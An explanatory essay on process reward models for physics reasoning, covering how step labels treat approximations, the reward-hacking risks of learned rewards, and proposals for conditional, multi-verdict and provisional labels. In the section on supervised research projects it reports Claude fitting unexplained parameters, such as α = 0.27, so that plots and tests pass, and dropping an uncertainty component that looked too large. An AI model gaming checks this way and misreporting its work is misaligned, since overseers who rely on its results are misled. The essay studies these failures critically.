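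*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a version of the product for training. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A step at 0.95 receives −0.05, while a step at 0.3 receives −1.20 and lowers the total as much as 23 steps at 0.95.

Another option is to reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success. Let V be the share of rollouts that reach the right answer from a given point. A step that raises V from 0.6 to 0.8 gets +0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1 gets −0.5. The small-angle step would probably get a positive reward on question A, about the pendulum's period, because it makes the equation easy to solve. It would get a negative reward on question B, about the bob's position after 65 periods.

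These rewards add up to the last V minus the first, because the values in between cancel. If the estimate of V after a sound approximation is too low, that step loses some reward but the next step gains the same amount, whereas under the other rules the loss isn't made up.

### Two sound routes to one answer

Suppose a model can solve a physics problem in two ways, both sound. The short route uses three approximations, each good enough for the question, and the PRM wrongly flags each one 30% of the time. The long route is exact and takes twelve steps, each of which the PRM wrongly flags 2% of the time. A solution earns a reward only if the PRM flags nothing. If the flags are independent and the short route's other steps always pass, the chances of a reward are

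short route: 0.7³ ≈ 0.34

long route: 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

A simple training method keeps the rewarded solutions and has the model imitate them. If the model starts by using each route half the time and exactly copies the mix of routes in those solutions, it takes the exact route 70% of the time after one round, 92% after three and 98% after five. By then it has almost stopped approximating, although every approximation it made was sound. Adding a reward for right answers wouldn't prevent this, because both routes give the right answer.

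The effect depends on the PRM flagging approximations more often than other steps. If it wrongly flagged every step 5% of the time, a five-step approximate solution would pass 77% of the time and the twelve-step exact one 54%, so training would favour approximating. The 30% is also an assumption. The physics PRM that Dong and colleagues trained raised false alarms on about 7.5% of sound examples. At that rate, three approximations would all pass 79% of the time, about as often as the exact route. But nobody has reported the rate for approximations alone, and none of the training experiments described below measured how often a model approximated before and after training. The shift towards exact methods is therefore an inference from how the reward works.

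Many problems in physics have no exact method to switch to, so a model might instead learn to leave the approximation unstated. If the PRM tends to flag "replace sin θ by θ", a solution that begins with "the period is 2π√(L/g)" gives it less to flag. The physics is the same, but the reader no longer sees the small-angle assumption that shows where the formula stops working. This is also an inference.

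*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false alarms are the less serious error, because rejecting a correct step makes the model explore more, while approving a wrong one may teach it bad reasoning. That seems right when false alarms are scattered. Xie and colleagues describe a PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels that gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23. A model that lost reward on that step could still earn it for similar conversions elsewhere. But if the PRM regularly flags the same method, the model can't recover this way, because further exploration only leads it to other methods.

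### When labels are too lenient

Lenient labels carry the opposite risk. Suppose a PRM passes the small-angle step 95% of the time, whatever the question. On question B, the short solution is wrong but earns the reward 95% of the time, while the exact one earns it 78% of the time. After five rounds of the same simple training, the model would use the bad approximation in 72% of its solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

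Checking the final answer protects against lenient step labels, provided the answer key is right, but does nothing about false alarms.

Neither safeguard works well against a constant adjusted to fit the answer. Suppose the problem gives the pendulum's measured period, 2.022 s, and asks for a derivation. The solver gets 2.007 s from the small-angle formula, multiplies by 1.0077 "to allow for air resistance", and matches the measurement. The arithmetic and the answer are right, and rollouts from that step will succeed. But nearly all of the correction comes from the width of the swing, and the air's buoyancy accounts for only about a hundredth of it. For a release at 40 degrees the factor should be 1.031, so the solver's formula would be about 2% off. A labeller has to check the physical reason for the factor to see that the step is wrong.

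### Experiments in mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for steps with rewards for answers on grade-school word problems. For the step reward, the model proposed 96 versions of each next step, a PRM trained on human labels picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the resulting solutions. For the answer reward, it learned to imitate solutions that reached the right answer. In a third version, it learned to imitate the solutions scored highest by a reward model trained only on final answers.

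The table shows the results for models that had first learned to imitate human solutions. At test time, a reward model chose among 96 attempts at each problem. The last column gives the share of right answers that had a mistake in the working, averaged over two raters. The range in brackets runs from the share in which both raters found a mistake to the share in which at least one did.

| Further training | Wrong answers | Flawed working behind right answers |
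|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Answer reward | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The kind of reward made hardly any difference here, and the gap between the models was far smaller than the disagreement among raters. When the model produced a single solution, with no selection from 96 attempts, it was wrong 34.4% of the time after training with the PRM and 35.0% of the time after training on answers alone.

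The reward mattered more for models that had seen only a few worked examples, but only if we include mistakes that just one rater found. With those included, 12.4% of right answers had flawed working after training on answers alone, compared with 5.5% after training with the outcome-trained reward model. If we count only mistakes that both raters found, the figures are 2.1% and 2.6%.

A reward model trained only on answers can still improve the working. Uesato and colleagues found that such a model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect this is because recognising a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be particular to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In physics, a reward model trained on answers might learn to accept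 the small-angle step because it often leads to a right answer, and its labels would then differ from a strict labeller's.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels a year later, but they used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning. In their most controlled comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which a larger PRM supplied. Step labels led to better choices than outcome labels at every amount of data. They attribute Uesato and colleagues' more equal result to the small number of step labels in that study. Their large PRM also did better on AP Chemistry questions, choosing right answers 80.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the outcome-trained model. These results show that step labels help to find good solutions, but not what a model learns when those labels determine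 its reward.

Evidence also suggests that rewarding answers alone leaves bad reasoning in place. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check olympiad solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The models answered 80.1% of the questions correctly, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning. The grading was strict. Every step had to follow logically, and spotting a pattern without proving it counted as an error. That standard suits an olympiad, but many good physics derivations would fail it, so using it in physics would exaggerate the gap between right answers and sound reasoning.

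### Why DeepSeek used fixed rules

DeepSeek avoided PRMs in training R1 partly because it is difficult to define and judge a step. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the company also held that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task. Developers can retrain the reward model to catch these shortcuts, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that this takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

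The objection covers every neural reward model used for reasoning tasks, including those that score only outcomes. DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, where no rule could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those rewards were for helpful and harmless answers, so this experience doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit a PRM. DeepSeek later used learned rewards for reasoning too, when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 using a model's verdicts on proofs.

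If DeepSeek is right that process reward models (PRMs) are prone to reward hacking, approximations are an obvious place for it to start. A PRM that can't tell a good approximation from a bad one will overrate some solutions, and training will push the model toward them. Checking the final answer with a fixed rule avoids this, but the answer key needs a sensible tolerance.

### Step rewards in science

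Zhao and colleagues trained their PRM, Sci-PRM, on about 16,600 solutions in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Many of the steps run code or search the web. For a step to get a positive label, any code has to run and any search has to return something, and then the share of rollouts that reach the reference answer has to be above a threshold. During the rollouts, an LLM judge also checks whether the solver chose suitable tools and used the results properly.

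The first test could favour approximations because code that runs for more than 300 seconds counts as a failure. An exact simulation that takes six minutes gets a negative label, while a rough one that takes ten seconds can pass. Zhao and colleagues set the limit for practical reasons and don't report how often it affected a sound step.

They then used Sci-PRM as a reward to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and compared Sci-PRM with a reward model trained only on the final results in the same data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

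| Test | Before training | Outcome-trained reward model | Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench (laboratory protocols) | 61.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Mol-Instructions (proteins and molecules) | 37.5 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

This is good evidence that step rewards can help in science. The large gain on Mol-Instructions may partly reflect familiarity, because Sci-PRM's training data included other problems from the same collection. But both reward models learned from that data, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The comparison doesn't include a reward that simply checks the final answer, like DeepSeek's. It also measures only answers, so we can't tell whether the reasoning improved, and none of the three tests covers physics, where approximations are most common.

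Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, did train on physics, using four small models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compares a model's solution with the reference and finds the first error. The reward is

r = e/(n + 1)

where e is the number of the step with the first error and n is the number of steps. A solution without errors earns 1. The model also receives feedback on the error, writes a revised solution, and learns from the reward for the revision.

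Under this formula, an early error lowers the reward more than a late one, and approximations usually come early. If GPT-4o wrongly flags step 2 of the four-step pendulum solution to question A, the solution receives 2/5, or 0.4. If the solver makes a real arithmetic error in step 4, the solution receives 4/5, or 0.8. Wrongly flagging a sound approximation would then reduce the reward three times as much as getting the final answer wrong.

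The training raised average accuracy over five sets of physics problems by 11 to 21 percentage points compared with asking the same models to think step by step, and by 5 to 13 points compared with letting them look up formulas, which was the best alternative. Arithmetic improved most consistently. For three of the four models, the share of wrong solutions that contained a calculation error fell by 21 to 33 points.

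Bad approximations would count as conceptual errors, which Jaiswal and colleagues define to include using a principle outside the conditions where it is valid. These errors were harder to remove, and the training did not reduce them reliably. For the smallest Qwen model, conceptual errors rose from 39% to 66% of wrong solutions on one test. Part of that rise is because the model made fewer mistakes overall, but if the solutions people classified are typical, conceptual errors still rose from about 27% of all problems to 33%. By the same calculation, they fell for the other three models, in one case from 53% to 23%.

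We can't credit the reward alone with any of these changes, because the feedback included retrieved formulas and the output of code that did the calculation correctly, and Jaiswal and colleagues didn't test the reward without that feedback. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Two supervised research projects

Exam problems have answer keys, but researchers often can only compare their results with a plot or an older program. Two physicists who supervised Anthropic's Claude on research projects found that it sometimes adjusted the calculation to make the results match.

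In December 2025, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. The calculation concerned a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The aim was to correct the prediction at a kink in the number's distribution, where the standard approximations break down. After three days Claude had a 20-page draft with plots that agreed with simulations.

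Schwartz read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Schwartz had also asked for an uncertainty band with three standard components, but Claude dropped one because it looked too large and then smoothed the curve. The whole paper depended on a formula that Claude had copied unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz eventually banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" when Claude used them to skip steps. The corrected paper took two weeks, and Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution that would have taken three to five months to produce alone.

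The cosmology project, which Nguyen (2026) describes in *Physics Is All You Need?*, had a more precise test. Nguyen supervised Claude as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster, and an established program supplied reference values for nine curves. For 33 of the project's 57 sessions, Claude adjusted coefficients in a design that treated a damping effect as the same in every direction. That approximation isn't valid when the motion of galaxies distorts their apparent positions, and each adjustment improved one curve while making another worse. Claude kept the design even when Nguyen suggested that it might be the problem. Once Nguyen explained that the damping depends on direction, Claude rebuilt the program in one session, and errors of 8–86% fell to 1–2%.

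Two curves still missed the target of 1%. Claude multiplied one term of the damping formula by a number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1%, and every test passed. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but Claude treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, and there was no such quantity. Setting α to zero pushed errors in other curves above 1%, a sign that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The correct fix was to apply the direction-dependent damping to this term too, which took three lines of code and no adjusted numbers. Nguyen argues that with α = 0.27 the program would have given wrong predictions for any universe with different parameters.

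A labeller couldn't reject α just because Claude had fitted it. The same theory contains other fitted numbers, and physicists accept them because each stands for a specific physical effect. Monte Carlo labelling would probably have marked the step correct, since the program went on to match the reference. Nguyen asked what α meant, and a good step label could add that kind of check to a test of results.

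The two projects do not isolate the effect of step rewards, because neither account describes how Anthropic rewarded Claude's reasoning in training or compares Claude with a model trained differently. A model could learn to adjust numbers from rewards for passing tests, from lenient step labels, or from the many examples of curve-fitting in human writing. The cases do show that this behaviour occurs in real research and that checking the output can miss it.

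### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues favour step labels for safety as well as accuracy. They argue that process supervision, or rewarding steps, is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Rewarding only results leaves the model free to reach them by means that nobody would approve of. They add that safer methods sometimes reduce performance, but this one also chose more correct answers, at least in mathematics.

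Uesato and colleagues also argue that step labels can reduce a model's incentive to tamper with its feedback. An assistant rewarded when its users report satisfaction could earn more by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant earns nothing for the better ratings that follow the nudge. Uesato and colleagues also expect step labels to favour reasoning that people can understand, which makes deception easier to notice.

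The case for rewarding endorsed reasoning is weaker when experts endorse different steps, as they often do even in mathematics. Suppose 60% of physicists would accept a certain kind of approximation. If each step's label is the average of their verdicts and a solution's score is the product of its labels, a solution with three such steps scores 0.6³, or about 0.22, and training steers the model away from steps that most experts accept. If the label follows the majority, the model learns to use those steps freely, even though 40% of physicists wouldn't accept them. Either way, the developer settles a scientific disagreement by choosing the labellers and the voting rule, and the model's users may never learn that experts disagreed.

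The argument about tampering holds whichever standard the judges use, because it only requires them to judge a step before its consequences are known. An expert can decide in advance that the small-angle formula is good enough for calculating a period to within 1%. But the argument doesn't apply to Monte Carlo labels. Sci-PRM labels a step largely by whether later steps reach the reference answer, so a model trained on such labels is still rewarded for results. If adjusting a constant reliably produces the expected answer, that step gets a good label even if no expert would endorse it.

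## How could a step label take account of purpose and precision?

When an expert accepts the small-angle formula for calculating a pendulum's period to within 1%, the label "correct" records neither the quantity nor the tolerance. A label could state the conditions under which it holds, give several verdicts instead of one, stay provisional until someone runs a check, or record how annotators' opinions were distributed. Researchers have tried parts of all four ideas, but often on whole answers instead of steps, and sometimes on tasks far from science.

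### Labels that name their conditions

For step 2 of the pendulum solution, "replace sin θ by θ", a conditional label could have two lines:

- Correct for the period to within 1%, for release angles up to about 23 degrees.
- Correct for the position after 65 periods to within 1 degree, for release angles up to about 8 degrees.

Both lines ignore the effects of air. At 20 degrees, the step passes for question A, about the period, and fails for question B, about where the bob is after 130.5 s. An annotator who accepts the step and one who rejects it could both agree to this label, which also covers pendulums neither has seen.

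The validity records that Nee and colleagues propose are the closest published scheme to such a label. For their example of two electrons on neighbouring sites, they calculate that the simple formula meets the tolerance for the energy gap when t/U is below 0.115, but meets the tolerance for the gap's response only when t/U is below 0.082. They wrote these records for small systems that they could solve exactly, and the limits are harder to find for most problems. Using the records to label the steps of a model's solution is still only a proposal.

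A rubric, which lists what a grader should look for in one problem, can name conditions with less work. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses 8 to 12 criteria per problem. Each has to be a single requirement that a grader can check, and the paper rules out vague ones such as "proper simplification". This is a good rule for approximations, because "simplifies the equation properly" leaves the whole decision to the labeller. A checkable criterion would be "uses a formula for the period that is accurate to 1% at 20 degrees".

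The grader also has to know the question. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), an LLM judge compares the model's solution with a reference solution without seeing the question, so it could tell A from B only by whichever method happened to be used in the reference.

### Several verdicts instead of one

A labeller could also answer four separate questions about a step. Is it accurate enough for this problem? Did the solver have good reason to take it, given what was known at that point? Did the solver state the assumption? Does the step help solve the problem?

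REVEAL, the dataset of general-knowledge reasoning, already separates some of these. Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check facts and logic as separate tasks, because they thought each kind of attention interferes with the other. In their example, a solution gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion is still labeled "correct" for logic.

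The split helped automatic judges. GPT-3's F1 score was 35.6 when it gave one verdict on a whole solution and 71.9 when the team combined its separate verdicts on each step. The verdict on usefulness was the least informative, because annotators found 98.6% of steps relevant and every model the team tested answered "relevant" every time.

Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) went further in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*. They had the model write its solution to each engineering problem under eight headings, one of them for its assumptions, and an LLM judge scored each heading out of 10. The judge's overall scores correlated closely with those of human graders (0.975), but that correlation doesn't measure how well the judge handled the assumptions in particular.

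However, the method adjusts each of the eight scores by multiplying it by the average score of the headings it depends on, divided by 10. Algebra that would otherwise score 10 gets 3 if it rests only on assumptions that scored 3. In a simple chain of eight headings, a solution that scored 8 under every heading before this adjustment would average only 4.2 after it.

Other rubrics lose the distinction earlier. Xu and colleagues give half credit to a step that has the right idea but contains "a local slip, missing condition, or incomplete execution", so a small sign error and an unstated regime of validity both score 0.5. A physics exam rubric in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) handles disclosure better, because one criterion gives full marks only if the student always makes clear which principle or equation is the starting point, whatever happens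 afterwards.

### Checking a step against its premises

To judge whether a step is justified, a labeller has to know which earlier steps it relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had a language model list these premises for each step. A judge then checked the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against only those premises. A step that is sound but relies on a wrong premise gets a separate label, "accumulation error".

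The method found more errors, and GPT-4o's average accuracy at labelling steps in grade-school problems rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. But it also raised more false alarms. On solutions to MATH competition problems that reached the right answer, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o and from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. These false alarms matter for approximations because the main worry is that labellers reject sound ones.

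Premise links work quite well on question B about the pendulum, where step 2 is the error and steps 3 to 5 are accumulation errors. On question A they could make the labels worse. A judge who checks the mathematics of "sin θ = θ" by itself will probably call it false, and steps 3 and 4 then become accumulation errors. One remedy would be to count the question's target quantity and tolerance among the premises of every approximation. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test anything like this, as all their problems were in mathematics.

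Premise links could also help with Rice's objection that many idealizations can't be judged individually. If two assumptions always feed into the same later step, a labeller can give the pair a single label.

### The pendulum with four verdicts

The table labels each step of the solution in this way. Step 5 belongs only to question B.

| Step | Question | Accurate enough? | Good reason for it? | Disclosed? | Useful? |
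|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignore air resistance | A | Yes | Yes: the bob is heavy | Yes | Yes |
| | B | Depends on the tolerance | Depends on the tolerance | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Replace sin θ by θ | A | Yes: 0.8% off | Disputed: the solver gives no reason | Yes | Yes |
| | B | No: 40 degrees off by the end | No | Yes | Only with a correction |
| 3. T = 2π√(L/g) | A | Yes | Yes: follows from step 2 | Yes | Yes |
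| | B | No | Yes: follows from step 2 | Yes | Only with a correction |
| 4. T = 2.007 s | A | Yes | Yes: follows from step 3 | Yes | Yes |
| | B | No | Yes: follows from step 3 | Yes | Only with a correction |
| 5. The bob is back at its release point | B | No | No: needs a period good to 0.08% | No | No |

Several of the earlier disputes disappear. The labeller who marked step 1 wrong because there is air in the room has no column for recording that objection, and the air hardly affects the answer to question A. *Hard2Verify* fails a correct calculation that uses a wrong number, while many teachers pass it. Here, steps 3 and 4 on question B are labelled both inaccurate and properly derived. Labellers also do not have to choose between step 2 and step 5 as the place where the solution to B went wrong. The inaccuracy enters at step 2. At step 5 the solver relies on the period for 65 swings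 without saying so, although an answer within 1 degree would need a period about ten times as accurate.

Two disputes remain. Labellers can't settle step 1 on question B without a tolerance. Over two minutes, air resistance would reduce the swing of a steel ball 4 cm across by roughly one to two degrees, which is acceptable if the answer may be off by 5 degrees but not if it may be off by only 1 degree. On question A, labellers can still disagree about step 2, because there is a good reason for it but the solver didn't write it down. Their instructions would have to specify whether a labeller may supply that reason.

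A third dispute recurs when a developer turns the verdicts into a reward, which has to be a single number. *TriPhysBench* adds its four ratings with weights of 25% for the observations used, 25% for the formula, 30% for the derivation and 20% for the conclusion. A developer who cares mostly about answers will choose different weights from one who wants to teach students.

Predicting extra labels is relatively easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes code for training PRMs with three labels: true, false and neutral. PRM800K also has a neutral label. A PRM could similarly give a separate output for each verdict.

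### Labels that wait for a check

A labeller who can't tell whether an approximation is good enough could mark it "provisional" and name the check that would settle the question. This is only a proposal for step labels, though some projects already withhold a verdict in some cases. Jacovi and colleagues leave the logic label undefined for a step that follows a faulty inference. The judge in *PhysScope* (2026) writes its grading rubric before it receives any solution, and returns "needs review" if it can't establish a reliable rubric. Its instructions forbid replacing a missing or ambiguous reference with its own solution.

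The weight in thick oil from Nee and colleagues' paper shows how a later check could change a label. At ε = 0.05, the proven limit on the simple approximation's error was 0.095, above the tolerance of 0.05, so a labeller without the exact solution would have to mark it provisional. The paper also gives a better approximation that keeps the next correction, and a formula that limits its error to about 0.012. The two approximations never differ by more than about 0.034, so the simple one's error can't exceed 0.047. That is within the tolerance, so the labeller can change "provisional" to "correct".

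The labeller has to choose a check that can detect the fault. An angle and its sine are both pure numbers, so the small-angle step passes a units check in both A and B. It also passes a check of the limiting case of a very narrow swing, because the formula is exact there. Working out the next term gives an error of about 0.75% in the period. That is enough to judge the step in A, but in B the labeller must also carry the error through 65 periods. Timing a real pendulum would be enough to judge both, but a fitted constant that means nothing, like the α = 0.27 in the cosmology project, can also pass a comparison with data.

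Provisional labels would also be hard to use while a model is still writing, because a PRM that steers the solution has to score each step immediately. They would be easier to use in training data, where the developer can wait to finalize them.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Some disagreements remain after every check because annotators want different things from the answer. In those cases, the label could record the share of annotators who accept the step. If three of five physicists accept it, the label would be 0.6 instead of "correct". Most experience with such labels comes from research on insults, irony and sentence meaning.

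Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied comments that five people had rated for bullying severity. All five agreed on only 4.1% of them. Two models could match the majority label about equally often and still differ greatly in how well they predicted the spread of votes. Adjusting the output probabilities of a model trained on majority labels gave most of the improvement in predicting that spread, and retraining on the full spread added only a little.

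That probably won't carry over completely to approximations. If a PRM has learned that "sin θ = θ" is always an error, lowering its confidence won't teach it that the correct label depends on the question.

A spread also doesn't show who voted which way. Bisharat and colleagues found, on a dataset that recorded annotators' gender, that predicting the spread matched both men's and women's judgments better but left the gap between the two groups as wide as before. In science, a label of 0.6 might mean that everyone found the step borderline, or that the engineers passed it and the mathematicians didn't. Knowing about the second case would help a developer building a tool for engineers, who could then follow the engineers' judgments.

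Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which systems predicted both the spread of labels and each annotator's own label. The three best systems overall predicted the individual labels first and built the spread from them. Annotators' explanations of their labels helped on the two datasets that included them. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well a system would predict a new physicist's labels.

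Reward models can also represent disagreement. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts an average and a spread, which can't distinguish two opposed groups from general uncertainty. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution, which had several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed strongly.

The evidence isn't all favourable. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested a model with a separate output for each annotator of hateful and offensive posts. This model was less confident than the ordinary one when it made mistakes at the boundary between the two categories (0.50 against 0.71), but it was the least accurate of three models on posts that annotators disputed. The paper notes that the model used the standard design, which isn't necessarily the best.

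Bullying also differs from physics in that there may be no fact about how severe a comment is. The small-angle period is 0.8% off whatever anyone thinks, so if someone rejects it for question A because of a calculator slip, keeping that vote would preserve an error. *VariErr NLI* (2024) has a method for separating such errors from real disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explaining each label in a sentence, and later judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the second round came two months later, and the annotators judged blind. A label was probably a slip if the person who gave it rejects it on rereading their explanation, but the disagreement is real if people stand by conflicting labels. This method would suit approximations well, because an annotator would write "fine for a rough period"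 in the explanation.

In science, at least one project treats disagreement as a defect instead. *DC-W2S* (2026) collects labels for biology steps from several automatic judges and rates each label's reliability as 1 minus the variance of their votes. If five judges agree, the rating is 1, and if they split three to two, it is 0.76. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from carelessness. But if the judges disagree because the problem doesn't specify the purpose, the method gives the label a low rating when it should record the reason for the disagreement.

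### Who would do the work?

One annotator giving four verdicts on each of five steps makes 20 judgments, and five annotators make 100 in total. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would need 16 million judgments, many of them from people who know the field, who are scarce. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* had a large team from a university physics department, but experts could check only 56 of the 70 problems in one test because the team lacked the people and expertise to check the rest.

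Not every step needs this treatment, though. In the pendulum solution, only steps 1 and 2 introduce an approximation, and only step 5 needs a precise value for the period. Software could check steps 3 and 4. Experts can also write a rubric once and leave a model to apply it. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research* with 100 tasks adapted from research papers. Each task would take a specialised doctoral student more than six hours. More than ten experts helped to prepare the tasks, and GPT-5.4 then graded every attempt against the rubrics. The choice of grading model matters. *HiPhO* (2025) compared two models as graders of a physics olympiad exam, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came much closer to the human experts' marks than GPT-4o did.

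### Who sets the tolerance?

A fixed tolerance is convenient, but it is usually wrong for some purposes. Wasiq and colleagues deduct nothing for a final answer within 5%. Under that rule, the small-angle formula would give an acceptable pendulum period for release angles up to about 50 degrees, which is generous for a physics laboratory and too loose to be useful for a clock.

Approximations make even final answers hard to check. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) reports that existing automatic checks are poor at recognising them. In one example, the reference answer contains ln 3 and the model's answer has a decimal that is about 0.1% off. The paper's method rejects an answer only if both a set of fixed rules and a language model reject it, but this still leaves the size of the acceptable error up to the language model.

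It may be better to label a step with the size of its error than with a verdict of right or wrong. A label such as "makes the period 0.8% too short" is true for every reader, and each can apply their own tolerance. This is also a proposal, and it works only where somebody can estimate the error, so it would do little for a mean-field calculation, for example.

### Problems that state no purpose

Many problems give neither a tolerance nor a reason for wanting the answer. One response is to repair the problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts rewrote or corrected 29 of the 50 questions in a test of condensed-matter physics, for example by adding a missing boundary condition or stating a convention. They had to drop only one question, so in that test at least, experts could fill most of the gaps.

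*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts the responsibility on the solver. It grades models on Chinese high-school exams and deducts marks for assumptions "unsubstantiated by the problem statement". That may be fair when an exam gives students all the information they need. But in the pendulum problem, the solver could lose marks for ignoring the air, and solvers can't start most research problems without making some assumptions of their own. GPT-5's score fell from 79 to 53 when the team graded its reasoning and efficiency as well as its answers, but the scores don't show how much of the drop came from unsupported assumptions rather than other faults or long-windedness.

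If a question doesn't specify how its answer will be used and can't be revised, the labeler can still record what the step would be good for. A label such as "accurate to 0.8% for the period" is useful even without that information.

### Learning to recite caveats

If models are rewarded for disclosing approximations, they will learn to do so whether or not they have checked them. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge to reward a clear explanation of "assumptions, approximations, and physical laws applied". A model trained on such a reward could write "valid for small angles" in every pendulum solution. On question B, the caveat would be true but the answer would still be wrong by 40 degrees. Models already sometimes ignore limits they have recognized, as when DeepSeek V4 Flash judged that a formula didn't apply and used it anyway.

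Wasiq and colleagues lower the score of a solution that contains filler, which should discourage the emptiest caveats. Developers could also prevent a step from making up for inaccuracy by stating its assumptions. If each of the four verdicts counted for a quarter of the reward, step 2 on question B would get a quarter just for stating its assumption, but if the accuracy verdict multiplied the rest, it would get nothing. A stricter rule would give credit only for caveats that include a number, such as "the error at 20 degrees is 0.8%, and the question allows 1%". A model could learn to write that sentence by rote too, but a labeller can check it with a calculator.
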